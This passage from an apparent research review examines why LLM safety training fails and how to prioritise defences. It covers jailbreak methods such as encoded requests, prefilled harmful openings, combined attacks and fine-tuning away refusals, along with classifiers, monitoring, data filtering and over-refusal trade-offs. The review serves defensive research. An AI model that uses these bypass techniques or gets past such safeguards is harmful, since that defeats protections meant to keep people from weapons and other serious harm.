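Developers then train the model on example responses. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and training raises the probability of each token in that refusal. Next, people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a common variant, skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The model keeps its harmful knowledge throughout but becomes less likely to use it.

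The resulting refusals are often formulaic. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares training on a fixed refusal, on a fixed but unrelated sentence, and on safe responses that address each prompt. Models learned the fixed refusal much as they learned the unrelated sentence, so a model can learn to refuse without connecting the refusal to what the request asks for. The paper suggests that later training can easily overwrite behaviour learned this way.

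According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking on "safe completions", which focus on whether the output is safe. Findings about stock refusals may therefore apply less well to newer models.

### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that safety training fails partly because it competes with other training goals. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction.

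Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests. One attack, which gave instructions that conflicted with refusing, drew harmful responses from GPT-4 on 8 of them. When the researchers reversed the instructions, it succeeded on none. Another attack of this type succeeded on 7 requests and an altered version of it on 2, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, so they call their confirmation indirect.

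*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness did worse than models trained on only one of them. Nearly half the neurons associated with the two goals were shared, and these shared neurons strongly affected the scores although they made up less than 5% of all neurons. This is good evidence that the two goals compete inside reward models, but a language model trained with their feedback may not have the same conflict.

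*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI agents after different sequences of training. Safer agents were consistently less helpful (R² = 0.77), and none of the trained agents was both safe and helpful. But the effects of safety training persisted through later helpfulness training, which is not what we would expect from a simple trade-off between the two. One possible explanation given in the paper is that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

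Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones. If safety always reduced helpfulness, models that refuse more harmless prompts should comply with fewer harmful ones. Competing objectives probably make safety training harder, but some developers evidently handle the conflict much better than others.

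### Inputs that safety training doesn't cover

Wei and colleagues' other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of input that never appeared in its safety training. It then follows a request in one of those forms that it would have refused if worded plainly.

When Wei and colleagues converted the 32 requests into a standard computer encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 11 of them. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one, and 29 of its responses were unclear because it could not reliably read the encoding. GPT-4 was less safe here because it understood more. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not fix the problem and could make it worse, unless safety training grew to match.

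Training a model against a known attack can also leave it vulnerable to others. An early Claude model refused every role-play attack in one test, and the researchers cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. It even refused a harmless request in the same format. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks worked.

Anthropic's more recent *Teaching Claude Why* concerns harmful actions, such as blackmail, rather than harmful requests. It reports that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve results on a separate assessment. Training on documents about the principles behind Claude's behaviour, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, did improve behaviour in situations unlike the training material. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and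 teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others worked best. The first result supports mismatched generalisation as an explanation, while the others suggest that developers can reduce the mismatch without anticipating every test.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) offers weaker support. It reports that combining attack types that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b mostly resisted one at a time raised the attack success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. The test used 70 prompts in seven categories, but these percentages correspond to one and five categories out of seven, so the increase amounts to four more categories in one small model.

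Mismatched generalisation also better explains why old public templates fail against many newer models while adaptive attacks still work, since developers can't train on attacks that nobody has written yet. This is an inference, because the public results don't show how much each developer trained on the old templates.

### Shallow safety training

Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. They tested small Llama-2 and Gemma models on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

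"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports an experiment on models that had received no safety training. When their responses were forced to begin with a refusal, Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma-7B's from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining already teaches a model to continue text naturally, and the most natural way to continue a refusal is to keep refusing. Safety training can therefore succeed on direct prompts by changing only the opening of the response.

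They then compared the trained models with their untrained versions, token by token, on harmful responses. The difference between the models' predictions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The probability of a whole response shows why this can go unnoticed:

P(harmful response) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

If training reduces the first factor to 0, the product is 0 even if the second factor is 1. The model would get a perfect score on a benchmark of direct prompts, but it has learned almost nothing about stopping once someone gets it past the opening. When the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful response, the trained Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

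Neither stage of training discourages this shortcut. People who write example responses don't normally start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Feedback applies to responses the model itself produces, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that feedback would penalize.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. In ordinary training on examples, the correction to a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.01, then 1 − *p* is 0.99. If a later token has a probability of 0.95 because it follows naturally from the opening, then 1 − *p* is 0.05. The correction to the later token is about 20 times smaller, so most of the learning happens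 at the start of the refusal.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where later tokens are nearly certain. If every later token has a probability above 1 − *ε*, its influence on the model's parameters is at most a constant times √(2*ε*). In their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to levels they describe as around 0.5. At that level, *ε* is about 0.5 and √(2*ε*) is about 1, so the bound is too loose to rule anything out. The measurements support the general tendency, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, but not the near-total concentration in the theorem.

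The best evidence that shallow safety training leaves models vulnerable comes from an experiment that made the training deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which the response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal.

| Type of attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the first 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker supplies the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
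| Automated search for a disguise | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained almost as useful, beating a reference model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. The attacks least like the training examples still worked fairly often, which fits mismatched generalisation. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training is necessary but not sufficient.

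*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) repeats the main finding with a different method, which trains models in stages. Averaged over three models, this method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a response 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. The models also became more robust when an attacker supplied the opening of the response.

Other work shows limits to this idea. Lyu and colleagues found that a response can turn harmful after a long refusal, so protecting more of the opening isn't a complete solution. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signals of harm get stronger as a harmful response continues, but are clear only at particular positions in the text. The model could use these signals to stop, but they don't reliably change what it writes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence for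 shallow training applies to selected models and settings and doesn't show that training changes only style.

Shallow training is the best-supported cause for small open-weight models, because robustness improved when researchers changed the training. This is harder to test in the largest closed models, since outsiders can't compare them with their untrained versions.

### Uneven refusal of plain requests

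Models do not reliably refuse harmful requests, even when no one disguises them. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3, without any jailbreak, complied with 8% of requests for help with human trafficking and 93% of requests to design surveillance systems.

Bugaud tested five open-weight models on 20 scenarios in each of seven domains. Each scenario paired an analytical request to identify a harm with an operational request for help committing it. Bugaud later repeated the test with five closed models, accessed through GitHub Copilot.

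| Domain | Compliance, five open-weight models | Compliance, five closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 0.0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Elections | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Labour | 49.7% | 3.7% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 9.4% |

The domain accounted for 36% of the variation among open-weight results, and the choice of model accounted for only 15%. Results also varied within a single domain. In the labour domain, the models never helped to exploit migrants but complied with 84.4% of requests about monitoring workers. In 79% of the surveillance cases, a model identified the harm in the analytical version and still gave substantial help in the operational one, so failure to recognise the harm doesn't explain the difference.

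A benchmark's ethics score could therefore depend on how many trafficking and surveillance prompts it contains. The closed models have a similar pattern at much lower levels, and Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 0.2% of operational requests on average. But Copilot adds its own instructions and filters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the models.

The exact figures are uncertain. Gemma 3 was both the main judge and one of the tested models, so its 8% and 93% come from grading its own responses. A second judge, Llama 3.3, agreed closely on a sample of 140 responses, but no human checked any of them. The open-weight models ran in a compressed form that may affect their safety. A stricter threshold for harmful help lowered compliance to 56.7% for surveillance and 1.7% for trafficking, so at least the contrast between the two does not depend on the threshold.

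Wording may also explain part of the difference between domains. Surveillance requests tended to use engineering language and claim an official role, which mildly disguised the harm, while the trafficking requests named the crime plainly. Bugaud lists five possible causes, including trigger words, how often each harm appears in the training data, and whether a specific criminal law covers it, but tests none of them. Developers may also want their models to help with workplace monitoring, since much of it is legal.

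A second evaluation, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025), found a similar spread. Contreras wrote ten safety policies and tested each with 25 prompts. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool. The impersonation policy is strict and bans any content falsely attributed to a real person, so some of the low scores may come from models following their developers' looser rules.

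Mismatched generalisation could also explain uneven refusal if developers collected many safety examples about trafficking and few about surveillance, but nobody has shown this. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) similarly says that earlier work on jailbreaks doesn't directly establish why models comply with requests that violate research ethics.

### What DeepScan measures

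Zhang and colleagues ran DeepScan, the diagnostic half of DeepSight, on 11 models. Each layer of a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. DeepScan finds the average point for safe samples and for harmful ones, and the distance between these two averages is the separation score.

Mistral Small had a separation of only 1.89. Zhang and colleagues link this to its poor result on Flames, the Chinese test of values, where it scored 26.74%. They argue that a model with overlapping representations can't reliably tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. However, it is unclear what the 26.74% measures, because they describe it as poor performance in the text but label the chart as attack success rate. If it is an attack success rate, Mistral Small would have responded safely about 73% of the time.

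Gemma 3 had the opposite problem. Its groups had a separation of 2,998.57, and it did poorly on harmful requests and medical facts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the groups are too far apart, so the model handles cases near the boundary poorly.

A theory in which both low and high separation are harmful can fit almost any result unless it states in advance which values are good. The 11 models also differ in size, developer and training data, any of which could affect both separation and safety. With 11 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. DeepScan also produces several measures, which researchers can compare with many benchmark scores. If they tested 20 pairs with no true correlation, and the tests were independent, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

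Raw distances are a poor basis for comparing models because each model has its own scale. Suppose the safe and harmful averages are 2 units apart in one model and 3,000 in another, and prompts within each group typically vary by 0.5 units in the first model and 1,500 in the second. The first model separates the groups better because the distance between them is four times the typical variation, compared with twice in the second. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any rescaling between models, so Mistral and Gemma may differ mostly in the size of their internal numbers.

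A ratio within one model avoids this problem. In Gemma, borderline samples are 3,893.43 units from the average safe sample, or 1.3 times as far as the average harmful sample is. This ratio is more interesting than the raw separation because it suggests that Gemma represents borderline cases as very unlike safe ones. It would not mean much, though, without the same calculation for the other models.

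DeepScan's other measures don't consistently match safety scores either. GLM-4.5-Air had one of the cleanest separations between fairness and privacy neurons but one of the lowest overall safety scores. Qwen2.5-72B had highly distinct representations of safe and unsafe behaviour and scored 86.97% on HarmBench, which fits the theory, but it is also one of the largest models in the group.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gives another reason to expect only a loose connection between separation and safe behaviour. It finds that models represent whether a request is harmful at a different position from whether to refuse it. A model can represent a prompt as harmless and still refuse it. Some attacks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact, so a model could have excellent separation and still comply with harmful requests. To test whether separation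 matters, researchers would need to change only the separation in a model and measure its safety again, much as Qi and colleagues did with the depth of safety training.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

In principle, a model that reasons before answering could notice a disguised request and correct a bad start. The evidence is mixed and thin.

On DeepSight's manipulation test, reasoning models averaged 11.6% and the other models about 30%. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two groups contain different models. The same caveat applies to DeepSight's algorithm scores, where reasoning models did worse on text and slightly better on images.

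Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is more informative. Reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast much more robust in the Cisco test, but that is only one model, and it was unusually weak without reasoning.

The purpose of the reasoning probably matters. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before committing to an answer. Its differences from the untrained version spread across the whole assessment and peaked near the decision, instead of clustering in the first few tokens. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so the assessment did influence the answer. An attacker who could control the decision could therefore still make the reply less safe.

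Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (2026) reports that prompts which set a model's goals against each other make reasoning models more vulnerable to attacks, as Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives would predict. Shida and colleagues used combined attacks to break gpt-oss-20b, which had also been trained to reason about safety before it answers. They suggest that complicated prompts use up reasoning the model would otherwise devote to safety, but they did not measure how the model divided its reasoning.

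Training a model to reason specifically about how to judge requests seems more promising than giving it a general ability to think for longer. To check this, researchers would need to run the same attacks on several models in three settings: no reasoning, ordinary reasoning and reasoning about safety.

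## What the gap implies for defence priorities

Every tier of models did worse on algorithm safety than on ethics, so Zhang and colleagues suggested that future work shift toward more robust algorithms. This advice assumes that effort does the most good where scores are lowest. That is sometimes true, but benchmarks don't provide the information needed to check it.

### The case for robustness

Models have little room left to improve on direct prompts. In ForesightSafety Bench, they responded unsafely to 1.9% of direct prompts about basic content and to 10.3% of the attacked versions. For the same number of prompts, perfect resistance to the attacks would therefore prevent about five times as many failures as perfect refusal of the direct prompts.

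A single successful jailbreak can enable several kinds of harm, including the hate speech that an ethics score is supposed to cover.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) also tested their harmful requests without any jailbreak in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. In chemistry and explosives, the two domains they discuss, every model refused almost every request. Yet hundreds of universal jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro across the five domains tested. Training these two models to refuse plain requests about explosives more reliably would therefore achieve almost nothing.

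Spending on robustness also seems to work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk FAR.AI published, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every system in the comparison was still jailbroken eventually. General ability was only weakly related to resistance (R² = 0.097), so developers can't count on more capable models being more robust.

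### What a low score leaves out

A safe rate doesn't show how often people send each kind of request, how much harm a failure does or what a fix would cost.

Jailbreaks might make up half of a test set but only one in 10,000 of the messages a real chatbot receives. A biased program for screening job applicants could harm people every day without anyone attacking it.

The harm caused by each failure also varies, partly because some jailbreaks make a model less competent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues cite newer research which found that this loss of competence disappears as models become more capable, so it is a poor reason to neglect defences.

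Before spending on defences, a developer has to know what needs fixing. DeepSight's algorithm dimension may include invented facts, which jailbreak defences would not reduce. "Robustness" is also too broad a category for a budget. With an expert choosing the attacks, FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains it found about as many in the newer model, or more. xAI may have fixed one domain without making the model more robust in general.

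### A rule for setting priorities

A simple estimate of the harm from one kind of failure is:

expected harm = requests × failure rate × harm per failure

A developer can then compare the cost of each possible defence with how much of that harm it would remove. All the numbers in this example are invented. Harm is in arbitrary units, where 1 might be an offensive joke.

| Kind of request | Requests per month | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
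|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive everyday requests | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 1 | 5,000 |
| Attacks seeking mildly harmful content | 2,000 | 30% | 1 | 600 |
| Attacks seeking severely harmful content | 2,000 | 30% | 100 | 60,000 |

A benchmark would show the same 29.5-point gap between everyday requests and attacks whether the attackers wanted offensive jokes or help with weapons. Everyday failures do eight times as much total harm as the attacks in the first case, but the attacks do 12 times as much as everyday failures in the second. The totals are equal when a successful attack does about 8.3 times as much harm as an everyday failure, so even a rough estimate of severity may be enough to rank the two.

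Spending on the larger source of harm does not always remove the most harm per dollar. Suppose a developer could halve the everyday failures for $100,000, removing 2,500 units of harm at $40 each. Cutting the success rate of the severe attacks from 30% to 20% would remove 20,000 units, but if it cost $1 million, each unit would cost $50. The everyday fix would then be slightly better value, although the attacks do far more harm in total.

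Defences can also do harm by refusing harmless requests. Suppose the attack defence is a filter that also reads a million harmless requests, and each wrongful refusal does 0.1 units of harm. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.38% of them does 380 units of harm, and one that refuses 0.05% does 50. Against the mild attacks, cutting the success rate from 30% to 20% prevents only 200 units of harm, so only the second filter does more good than harm. Against the severe attacks, both filters prevent far more harm than they cause. This is a good reason to begin with filters for a few very dangerous subjects.

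The rule treats the number of requests as fixed, but an attacker who fails can try again. Cutting the success rate from 30% to 20% raises the average number of attempts needed from 3.3 to 5, which may only be a nuisance. The reduction matters more if the developer blocks an account after three attempts. If attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the block is then 66% at a 30% success rate, 49% at 20% and 3% at 1%.

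The rule is least reliable for rare disasters, because nobody has good data on how much harm they would do or how often attackers would manage to cause one. A developer may prefer to set a minimum level of protection against them first, then use the rule to divide the rest of the budget.

### How the defences compare

The main types of defence act on different parts of the calculation. Account monitoring limits the number of attempts, most training lowers the failure rate, and removing dangerous knowledge lowers the harm each failure causes.

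| Defence | Scores it should raise | Where it does little |
|---|---|---|
| Broader safety training | Ethics, and plain requests in neglected subjects | Unfamiliar attacks |
| Training on adversarial examples | Resistance to attacks like the examples | Unfamiliar attacks, invented facts |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Plain and disguised requests in the subjects they cover | Bias, invented facts |
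| Account monitoring | Few benchmark scores, because most tests don't include it | First attempts, ordinary mistakes |
| Filtering of training data | Requests that need specialist knowledge, with or without an attack | Hate speech, bias, information that the user supplies |
| Domain-specific rules | Specialist fields, including wrong advice | General-purpose chatbots |

Few studies compare many defences under the same conditions. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) tested 29 defences against 19 attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small, older open model. The averages below cover all 19 attacks.

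| Defence on Vicuna-7B | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Editing individual layers of the model (Layer-AdvPatcher) | 38% |
| Adding safety examples to training (Safety-Tuned LLaMAs) | 25% |
| Adversarial training (C-AdvIPO) | 25% |
| Classifier on prompts (Prompt Guard) | 22% |
| Reasoning model that checks for unsafe content (GuardReasoner) | 16% |

These averages hide large differences between attacks. Adversarial training cut one conversational attack's success rate from 77% to 1%, but another attack's only from 78% to 55%. A filter for improbable text stopped nearly all attacks of one automated type, which produces gibberish, but let through more than half of the conversational ones. One simple rewording attack succeeded 54% of the time without a defence, and none of the 29 defences brought its success rate below 35%. Chen and colleagues conclude that many defences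 are suited to particular attacks and that developers should combine several layers.

The comparison measures only attack success, so a defence that made the model refuse everything would rank first. Vicuna had much weaker safety training than current models, which probably makes the defences look more useful than they would be on a newer model.

Published defences often weaken when attackers adapt, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found for all 12 of the recent defences it tested.

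#### Safety training

Broader safety training is the natural way to fix uneven refusal. The open-weight models in Bugaud's test were far weaker on surveillance than on human trafficking, so adding training examples about surveillance would probably help more than adding examples about trafficking. This training adds no overhead when the model is in use, but it can make the model refuse too much.

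Training on adversarial examples targets the gap more directly. Its main problem is coverage. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that this training stays brittle when the examples include too few attack strategies, as the account of mismatched generalisation would predict. Developers therefore have to keep adding examples as attackers find new strategies.

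#### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program that checks requests, responses or both, and can block them. Anthropic published one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real users' requests. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, describe several designs that need less computation.

The older system used separate classifiers for requests and responses, so attackers could hide harm that was visible only when the two were read together. The new designs evaluate the whole exchange. In the final version, a classifier called a probe, which needs very little compute, checks the model's internal activations and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier that needs more.

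Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each design. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got detailed responses to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
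| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final version adds less than 1% to the computation required, down from about 23% for the older design.

The size of the improvement in over-refusal depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. The final version also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs. Still, it refuses only about one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals are presumably correct.

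The evidence that the two-stage design is more robust is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Combining layers helps most when they make different mistakes. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. The probe's judgements overlapped less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' judgements did with each other, and pairing the probe with an external classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two external classifiers.

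The strongest result for filtering comes from protecting secrets, which is easier than blocking harmful content because a filter can look for a known password, while dangerous instructions have no fixed wording. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models secrets to protect and tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter that checked responses before the user saw them leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

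#### Monitoring and domain rules

Account monitoring can stop an attacker who needs many attempts, but ordinary safety scores don't reflect this. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that evaluations largely focus on model-level safeguards and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. A company that spent its whole safety budget on monitoring might therefore protect the public better without raising its benchmark scores.

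Developers can also reduce over-refusal by knowing who is using a model. GovAI recommends giving vetted researchers special access, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the restrictions for them. A vetted virologist could then get answers that the public version withholds.

Domain-specific rules limit what a system does in a particular setting. Version 1.0 of TC260's framework asks developers to remove features people might abuse, keep services within a preset scope, and trace the end use of AI systems to prevent high-risk applications such as making weapons. It also calls for classifying systems by risk and testing them accordingly, which roughly weights failures by harm.

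Rules like these can have little downside. A bank's customer-service chatbot doesn't need to discuss pathogens, and limiting it to banking would inconvenience few customers. A hospital could require its chatbot to take every drug dose from an approved database, which would address invented facts, a problem that jailbreak defences don't address. TC260 gives no measurements of cost or over-refusal. A narrow scope is also much harder to define for a general-purpose assistant.

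### What stronger refusal costs users

Scale AI points out that strengthening safeguards can increase over-refusal and that safety evaluations rarely measure both together. DeepSight does measure both, using XSTest's mix of harmless and harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe two very different results:

- Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash accepted every harmless request but refused only 36% of the harmful ones.
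- InternLM3-8B refused 81% of the harmful requests but accepted fewer of the harmless ones than other models did.

Doubao and InternLM have almost identical overall content safety scores (0.75 and 0.74), but these scores leave out XSTest. A buyer who saw only them could not tell that one model refuses more than twice as many of the harmful XSTest requests as the other.

The better choice depends on the setting. Zhang and colleagues don't state InternLM's acceptance rate in their discussion, so this example assumes 90%. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones that look dangerous, and each wrongful refusal does 0.1 units of harm. Doubao fails to refuse 640 harmful requests. InternLM fails to refuse 190, but it also refuses 10,000 harmless requests, which adds 1,000 units of harm. InternLM is the better choice only if each harmful response does more than about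 2.2 units of harm. Doubao might be better for a chatbot that helps novelists, while a service for chemistry students would probably need InternLM's higher refusal rate.

Doubao's 36% may exaggerate the danger, because a model can respond safely without refusing, for example by explaining why a plan is harmful. The results from Al Hasan and Biswas also suggest that a model can become safer without wrongly refusing more requests. Before accepting more wrongful refusals to improve safety, a developer should check whether better training data would reduce both wrongful refusals and unsafe responses.

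### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who runs a downloaded open-weight model can leave out its classifiers, and the developer has no account to monitor. Any protection the developer wants in every copy must therefore be inside the model, and even that is fragile. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, explains that a small amount of further training can often remove refusal behaviour, and that the difference between a model with and without its safeguards often grows with model size.

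Under the rule, a determined attacker's success rate against such a model is close to 100%. The developer can still reduce the harm from each failure by making sure the model never learns the most dangerous information.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. In another, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless.

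The filtered models did much worse on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, with no measured loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. It took 80 GPUs about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per GPU-hour. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training designed to restore the missing knowledge, whereas most earlier protections for open-weight models failed within a few hundred steps.

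Filtering has a drawback that over-refusal tests would miss. The model doesn't refuse a legitimate question about virology, but it may not know the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A second technique, which disrupts how the model processes harmful material internally, reduced this problem, but none of their defences withstood an attacker who combined retraining with information supplied in the prompt.

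The cost of ten thousand training steps is also a small obstacle. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such retraining run would cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable data, though some attackers would lack the skill. FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the strongest closed products at more than $14,000, but the two figures are for different kinds of attack.

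Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was larger in larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral data improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, even in the most expensive case, retraining restored the lost ability for $47 to $79. Protein models are a different technology from chatbots, so these results are only indirect evidence about language models trained on text.

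Maiwald and colleagues call data filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far and describe protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem. Before releasing an open-weight model, developers should therefore test what it can do with its safeguards removed, because they can't withdraw it afterwards.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is meant to define the least protection that every leading model should have. Under version 1.0 (Timm et al., July 2026), developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a published range of common jailbreak techniques and combinations of them. No known or easily discovered jailbreak in that range should reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

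The standard requires only defences that several leading developers already use and have described publicly. According to Timm and colleagues, meeting it doesn't make a model secure, but failing it means somebody can break the model in a way that better engineering would have prevented. In their July tests, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly fell short.

To help developers reach the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers:

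- Monitor the model's reasoning and internal signals as well as its final response.
- Filter requests and responses independently, taking the whole conversation into account.
- Train the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's.
- Test combinations of attacks instead of single ones.

The cost of doing this is unclear. Timm and colleagues present the recommendations as a low-cost way to meet the standard, but they also say the strongest safeguards took more than a year to develop. Smaller companies would benefit from published methods but would still have to build and run the classifiers and check them for over-refusal.

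*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models and domains to test most closely. A requirement suits severe harms, where estimates for the priority rule are least reliable. A government could insist on the standard for weapons and cyberattacks and let developers weigh costs and benefits in other domains.

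Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, so a pass is weak evidence that a model can withstand a persistent expert. In a set of 600 human-labelled responses, the automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed ones. A model close to the threshold could therefore pass by mistake.

The standard also sets no limit on over-refusal. A model that refused every question about chemistry could pass the chemical part, so a government that adopted the standard would still need to check how many harmless chemistry questions the model answers.
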